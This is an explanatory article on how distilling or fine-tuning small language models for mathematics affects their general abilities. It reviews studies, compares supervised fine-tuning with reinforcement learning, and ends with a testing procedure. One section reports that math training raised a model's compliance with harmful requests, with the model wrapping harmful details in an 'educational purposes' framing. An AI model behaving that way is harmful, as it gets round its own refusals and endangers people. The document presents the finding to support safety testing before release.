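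Two later papers suggest that the threshold is real but doesn't depend on size itself. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models of different sizes perform alike once they predict their pretraining text equally well, and that some abilities appear only when this prediction error falls below a certain level. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning moves the point of emergence towards weaker models. On one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, fine-tuning on all the data moved that point below every model in the study, and using less data made it observable again. Something similar could have happened to T5. Its curve after specialization could be smooth because training moved the threshold below 250 million parameters rather than removing it.

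### Choosing the training data today

Fu and colleagues used one source of questions, one teacher and one filter, and didn't compare them with alternatives. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on such choices, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 31,600 examples each time.

For mathematics and science, the best way to choose questions was to have a language model answer all of them and keep those with the longest answers. For code, it was to keep the questions a model rated hardest. These methods raised average scores in mathematics and code by 4 to 6% compared with choosing at random. They look a lot like the complexity rule from the prompting paper, applied to training questions. The longest solution to a given question isn't necessarily the best one to train on, though. When Guha and colleagues kept only the shortest answers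 in mathematics, the students averaged 63.7% on mathematics tests, against 64.8% with random answers, and Hassid and colleagues found similarly small differences.

Sampling many answers per question, as in 2023, still works well, and Guha and colleagues settled on 16. Filtering the answers did not help. Student models averaged 61.4% in mathematics when trained on answers that GPT had checked, against 64.8% when trained on a random selection of the same size. The 2023 filter may still have been useful, because more than half of Codex's solutions were wrong and Fu and colleagues could check them against known answers. DeepSeek-R1, the teacher in the 2025 test, makes far fewer errors.

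QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scores higher on several of the benchmarks. Students trained on QwQ-32B's reasoning scored 71.6% in mathematics, compared with 64.8% for DeepSeek-R1's students. Guha and colleagues then used QwQ-32B to build a set of 1.2 million examples. OpenThinker3-7B, the model trained on that set, scored 53.3% on AIME 2025 with supervised fine-tuning alone, while DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size scored 38.0%.

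### Whether small students can follow strong teachers

A strong teacher's solutions may be too hard for a small student to learn from. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained students of different sizes on solutions to the same MATH problems. They compared long reasoning chains with short ones, and solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter teacher. They averaged the students' scores over five mathematics benchmarks.

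| Qwen2.5 student | Short chains | Long chains | Small teacher | Large teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models of up to 3 billion parameters learn better from short chains and weaker teachers. The table supports the claim about short chains, but the difference between teachers is under a point at 1.5 billion parameters and disappears by 3 billion. The 3B student scored 45.9% when trained on a mix of one long chain for every four short ones, better than with either kind alone.

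But none of these figures show how well the students did before training. Kajitsuka and colleagues reran the experiments with the published code and data and added that baseline. In most cases the student got worse, whichever teacher it had, so the original comparison largely showed which training did less harm. Li and colleagues had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which removes the advantage a strong teacher has from solving more problems.

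Kajitsuka and colleagues then tested 15 BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which the teachers beat the untrained students by more than 30 points on average, and trained students on all the solutions each teacher got right. Training now usually helped. When they compared large and small teachers, the weaker teacher still had an advantage with the smallest students on eight of the eleven tasks where training helped. A similar pattern appeared on only two of ten tasks when they compared long and short chains. Where one teacher was much stronger than the other, its students did as well or better, mostly because it supplied more correct solutions. The test sets have only about 100 questions per task, so the individual counts are rough.

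This helps explain why distillation worked so well in 2023. FlanT5 trailed Codex by at least 47 points on GSM8K at every size, so it had plenty to learn. A current small model has often already seen a lot of mathematics, and training it on a few thousand more solutions can make it worse.

In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (November 2026), Kim, Jung and colleagues studied what such students learn. They trained three models of up to about a billion parameters on solutions from teachers that ranged from verbose to brief. In 41 of 54 combinations of student and teacher, the student scored lower than it had before this training, and scores often fell even when the teacher was brief. Students trained on the longest solutions learned to write "wait" and recheck their work, but frequently got stuck in loops.

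The team traced this behavior to a small set of directions in the weight changes. Removing them cut the average response from 4,820 tokens to 1,075 and raised accuracy on MATH problems from 13.9% to 24.7%, still below the untrained students' 26.9%. So these students seem to have learned to imitate long reasoning without gaining much of the ability. The training sets had only about 1,000 to 2,300 problems, and more data might have changed this result.

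Larger students can benefit from long chains, but perhaps not from all of each chain. In *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the student find the shortest opening of the teacher's solution that seemed sufficient, then finish the solution itself. They trained the student on the combined solutions that reached the correct answer. A 7B model trained this way averaged 39.6% on four sets of competition problems, compared with 36.0% after training on full chains and 31.8% before training. Part of the gain may come from the student writing the endings in its own style rather than from the shorter openings.

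With enough good data and further training, a model with only 3 billion parameters can solve very hard mathematics problems. The model in *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) scored 94.3% on that year's AIME. It is about the size of the FlanT5 model that reached 22.4% on primary-school problems. Xu and colleagues first trained it on several solutions per problem from strong teachers, and then on hard problems with chains of at least 5,000 tokens. Training on such material had hurt the 3B student models in 2025. They then used reinforcement learning and a round of training on the model's own best solutions, so distillation accounts for only part of the result.

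## Checking what the specialized model has lost

Fu and colleagues measured the losses on BIG-Bench Hard, whose 26 sets of reasoning problems range from calendar dates to judgments about causes. They tested each FlanT5 model before and after specialization, using both answer-only and chain-of-thought prompting.

| FlanT5 size | Answer only | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 250M | 24.2 → 3.1 | 25.9 → 0.1 |
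| 760M | 30.3 → 6.5 | 30.9 → 0.3 |
| 3B | 39.9 → 3.2 | 35.8 → 0.0 |
| 11B | 47.4 → 19.6 | 41.8 → 0.0 |

The training had taught the models to write chains of thought, but they now solved almost no problems outside mathematics when they used them. Before specialization, the 11B model had beaten the much larger PaLM on answer-only prompting, 47.4% to 37.4%, and had nearly matched it with a chain of thought.

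The losses came almost at once. Fu and colleagues saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, after every 10,000 training items. By the 3B model's first checkpoint, less than a tenth of the way through its first pass over the data, its chain-of-thought score was already zero and its answer-only score had fallen by about two thirds. The 250M model's scores had collapsed in the same way by 20,000 items. Math scores improved much more slowly. The 3B model's math scores leveled off after about 90,000 items, and the 250M model's were still improving in its third pass.

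### Two smaller trade-offs

Late in training, the mathematics scores fluctuated, and the checkpoint with the best GSM8K score wasn't the best on the other three arithmetic sets. For the 3B model, choosing the checkpoint by the other sets lowered the GSM8K score by 2.6 points and raised the score on those sets by 1.8. The changes were the same for the 760M model, while the 250M model lost 2.0 points on GSM8K and gained only 0.3 on the other sets. Fu and colleagues recommend choosing the checkpoint that does best on the kind of problem the model is meant for.

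That is sensible advice, but the figures probably overstate the trade-off, because they come from the same validation questions used to choose the checkpoints. The checkpoint chosen for doing best on a set of questions can't score below another on that set, so some gap would appear even if the checkpoints differed only by luck.

The format of the training items mattered too. When the team trained the 3B model only on items with worked examples, it improved on GSM8K both with and without examples in the prompt. When they trained it only on items without examples, its zero-shot score rose while its few-shot score gradually fell. The second model was getting better at the problems but losing the ability to handle a prompt that starts with examples, so a falling score doesn't always mean that a model has lost the underlying skill. Fu and colleagues mixed the formats in their main runs to avoid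 this loss.

### Does limited capacity explain the losses?

Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to the limited capacity of small models. The evidence for this is thin, mainly because they didn't train a large model on the same data. PaLM and Codex do well on both arithmetic and BIG-Bench Hard, but neither was trained this way. Fu and colleagues point out that Codex specialized in code and can still solve many text problems, but training on code is very different from training only on solutions to school word problems.

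Most of the general score was lost before most of the mathematics gain arrived, which also doesn't fit well with the idea that training moved capacity from general tasks to mathematics. If it had, the losses should have grown along with the gains. Larger models didn't consistently keep more of their answer-only scores. The 11B model kept the most, at 41%, but the 3B model kept only 8%, less than the 760M model's 21%.

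Another possible cause is that the training data contained only arithmetic. A network trained on one task often gets worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and the usual remedy is to mix in data from the other tasks. Fu and colleagues didn't try that, so we can't tell from their results whether the loss came from limited capacity or a lack of general data.

The zeros are also suspicious because many BIG-Bench Hard tasks have a fixed list of possible answers, so even random guessing should score well above zero. A model that scores 0.0% is probably not giving answers that the scoring program can recognize. After training on so many word problems, it may well write out arithmetic and end with a number whatever the question is. The paper doesn't report how many responses contained a valid answer, so readers can't tell how much of the drop came from lost reasoning ability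 and how much from answers in the wrong format.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

Newer models show similar losses, though the training method makes a large difference. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, on 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct solutions and the other by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers.

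| Test | What it measures | Before | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
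| HaluEval | Spotting made-up information | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Fine-tuning improved performance in science as well as mathematics but badly damaged instruction following, which reinforcement learning left intact. The individual scores are safer to use than the paper's averages, because the paper reports an average of 60.0 for the reinforcement-learning model on four non-mathematical reasoning tests, but those four scores average 51.0.

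The HaluEval result has the same problem as the zeros from 2023. The test asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing should get about half of them right, and a score of 2.3% almost certainly reflects a formatting or scoring failure. Another team fine-tuned the same base model for one pass over similar data and measured 76.0%.

The IFEval drop looks more real, partly because the test measures whether a model follows a required format. For one prompt, which asks for a resignation email with the title in double angular brackets, Huan and colleagues compared each trained model's response with the tokens the base model would have chosen. The reinforcement-learning model differed at 14 tokens and the fine-tuned model at 158. Many of those 158 were words like "wait" and "alternatively", a habit carried over from mathematics.

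Reinforcement learning probably changes less because the model learns from its own attempts, which are already close to how it writes. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *How and Why LLMs Generalize* that the two methods alter a similar share of a model's parameters, so that share doesn't seem to explain the difference.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, repeated the comparison on smaller models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after fine-tuning but still scored 76.1% after reinforcement learning. They also found that fine-tuning quickly created many specialized features inside the models and that these features changed little during the rest of training, which fits the early collapse in 2023.

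But different teams can get very different scores for the same model even before any training. Shi and colleagues measured 26.0% on MATH500 for the untrained Qwen3-4B, and another team measured 70.8%. Since the prompt and scoring can change a baseline this much, some of the reported gains and losses must be changes in how well a model suits a particular test's prompt and scoring.

Huan and colleagues also examined 15 other models, dividing each model's average relative change on non-reasoning tasks by its relative gain in mathematics. This ratio was negative for all nine fine-tuned models and positive for five of the six that had used reinforcement learning. Two fine-tuned families came in two sizes, which provides the closest thing to the comparison missing from the 2023 paper. In both, the 32B model did better than the 7B one, with ratios of −37 versus −166 in one family and −25 versus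 −35 in the other.

This gives the capacity explanation some support, but the measure is flawed because a model that gains little in mathematics scores very badly even if it loses little elsewhere. In the 14B experiment, a version fine-tuned on shorter solutions scored −250, compared with −41 for the version in the table, even though it lost less on the non-reasoning tests.

### Longer training and stronger models

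Some of these losses may be temporary. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long solutions. After one pass over the data, its IFEval score had dropped from 64.2% to 54.3%, much as in the earlier work. In a run of eight passes, the score fell to 36.1% a quarter of the way through the first pass, then recovered and finished at 68.9%. Repeating the experiment with three random seeds gave almost the same curve.

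Response length helps explain the dip. At the lowest point, the average response to an IFEval prompt was about 28,000 tokens, up from 3,700, and the limit was about 32,800, so many responses probably ran out of room before reaching an answer. By the end of training, the average was back to 3,900. The model had learned to reason at length before it learned when to stop, and during that period its scores were a poor measure of its abilities.

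Longer training wouldn't necessarily have restored the 2023 models' lost abilities, though. The 3B FlanT5 was trained on about 260,000 items over two passes, more than the roughly 164,000 over eight passes in Ren and colleagues' work, and its chain-of-thought score on BIG-Bench Hard never recovered. IFEval scores didn't recover in some newer models either. After eight passes, they were down from 55.2% to 42.3% in IBM's Granite-4.1-8B and from 51.1% to 46.9% in InternLM2.5-20B.

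Ren and colleagues also gave the same training to four sizes of Qwen3.

| Qwen3 size | MATH500 | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 58.9 → 56.2 | 35.0 → 33.7 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 22.0 → 33.7 |
| 4B | 70.8 → 86.2 | 49.2 → 47.7 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 35.5 → 64.8 |
| 8B | 76.8 → 90.1 | 54.8 → 56.6 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 55.2 → 69.5 |
| 14B | 77.8 → 95.1 | 64.2 → 68.9 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 61.8 → 74.4 |

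The 14B model improved on everything here, while the 1.7B model got slightly worse even at mathematics. The paper isn't quite right to describe the smallest model's changes as marginal or negative on all benchmarks, since its MMLU-Pro score rose by nearly 12 points and its HaluEval score by nearly 18. Still, its results don't show the trade-off that Fu and colleagues described, in which a model loses general ability as it gains mathematical ability, because its mathematics didn't improve.

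The training data strongly affected the outcome. When the team removed the long reasoning and kept only the short final solutions, the 1.7B model's IFEval score rose to 40.6%, so a small model can get better at following instructions while training only on mathematics. When the team gave the 14B model human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, its IFEval score fell to 52.8% and its programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. Capacity may still matter, but it doesn't by itself determine how much a model loses when it specializes.

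However, Ren and colleagues started from models without instruction tuning, which had plenty of room to improve at following instructions. The 2023 study started from FlanT5, which was already instruction-tuned and so had more ability to lose.

### The cost in safety

The same training made the models more likely to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues tested them on 300 such requests and used GPT-4.1 to judge the responses. Qwen3-14B-Base fully complied with 20.0% of the requests before training and 53.7% afterwards, although the training data contained only mathematics. After training on the short solutions to the same problems, it complied with 23.3%, so the long reasoning seems to have caused most of the change.

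In the cases Ren and colleagues read, the base model often refused briefly. The trained model began with warnings, wrote that the request was "for educational purposes", and then gave the harmful details. An automatic search for such phrases flagged 67.3% of the trained model's responses, compared with 6.3% of the base model's. Ren and colleagues suggest that the training strengthens a general tendency to look for ways around obstacles, including refusals. This is plausible, but a phrase search can't show what causes the compliance. The 2023 paper included no safety tests, so nobody knows whether training on its short arithmetic solutions had a similar effect.

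### Losses under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent forgetting. One of the six reinforcement-learning models in Huan and colleagues' larger comparison, DAPO-Qwen-32B, did slightly worse on non-reasoning tasks than its base model. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles images as well as text, with rewards for reasoning alone, and its performance on a visual perception task fell by 7%. When they mixed in general data and kept adjusting the weight of each goal during training, performance rose by 2% instead. Their experiments cover only models that handle images, but they test a remedy that the 2023 study left out.

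Reinforcement learning does not reliably repair earlier damage either. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning data and then applied reinforcement learning. The average on six tests outside mathematics fell from 55.3% at its best checkpoint to 51.1% at the end of fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 54.6%. But the IFEval score, which fell from 61.4% to 52.1% during fine-tuning, was still only 52.3% after reinforcement learning, a loss the average does not show.

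Jin and colleagues also found that scores outside the training task peaked early in fine-tuning and then declined, the opposite timing to what Ren and colleagues found. The two studies used different models, data and tests, and neither pattern is safe to assume for a new model.

The advantage of reinforcement learning may also depend on how long the fine-tuning lasts. Ren and colleagues ran fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same problems for the same number of updates. The fine-tuned model scored 68.9% on IFEval, against 65.9% and 69.7% for two versions of reinforcement learning, and it was far ahead in mathematics. They didn't match total computation, so the results aren't a general ranking of the methods.

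### A checking procedure

The tests and acceptable losses should be written down before training starts, because a bad score is easy to explain away afterwards. The tests should cover the target task, similar problems from another source, instruction following, general reasoning, harmful requests, and a sample of the prompts real users will send. If users will put worked examples in their prompts, some of the tests should too. Both the original and specialized models need to be run on every test with the same script and settings, since published baselines can differ by 40 points or more.

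For each response, the script should record whether the model finished before the length limit, whether it gave a recognizable answer, and whether that answer was correct. Jin and colleagues tracked format errors separately and found that their model's reasoning kept improving well after it had learned the format. Suppose a model used to get 250 of 500 questions right and now gets 100, but the script finds an answer in only 200 responses. The model is still right half the time when the script finds an answer, so it may have lost mostly the format.

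The answered questions might be the easy ones, so someone should read about 50 of the failures and rerun the test with a more explicit instruction about the answer. For multiple-choice questions, the script can also compare the probabilities the model gives to the options, without requiring a written answer. If the score recovers, the problem is the answer format, and adding some general items to the training data may fix it.

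The model should first be tested within the first tenth of the first pass through the training data, then several times in each later pass. A sharp early drop in its score is a reason to look at the responses but not necessarily to stop training, given how far Qwen3-14B recovered. The questions used to choose the final checkpoint shouldn't also be used for its reported score, so it makes sense to set half of them aside for that score.

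Small drops are often chance. Because both models answer the same questions, one can count the questions that went from right to wrong, $b$, and from wrong to right, $c$. As a rough rule, a drop is probably real if

$$b - c > 2\sqrt{b + c}$$

If the specialized model loses 60 questions and gains 30, the difference of 30 is well above the threshold of 19. If it loses 35 and gains 25, the difference of 10 is below the threshold of about 15, so more questions are needed to tell whether the model has gotten worse.

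Whether a loss should stop a release depends on what the model is for. If a program sends it only arithmetic problems, a zero on BIG-Bench Hard may not matter. A real drop in anything the product needs should stop the release, even when the cause is only format, because users will see the same broken answers. A clear rise in compliance with harmful requests should also stop it if people can type whatever they like. An increase like the one from 20.0% to 53.7% would exceed any reasonable limit. After a fix, developers should rerun every test and check each score against its own limit, since an average can recover while instruction following does not.
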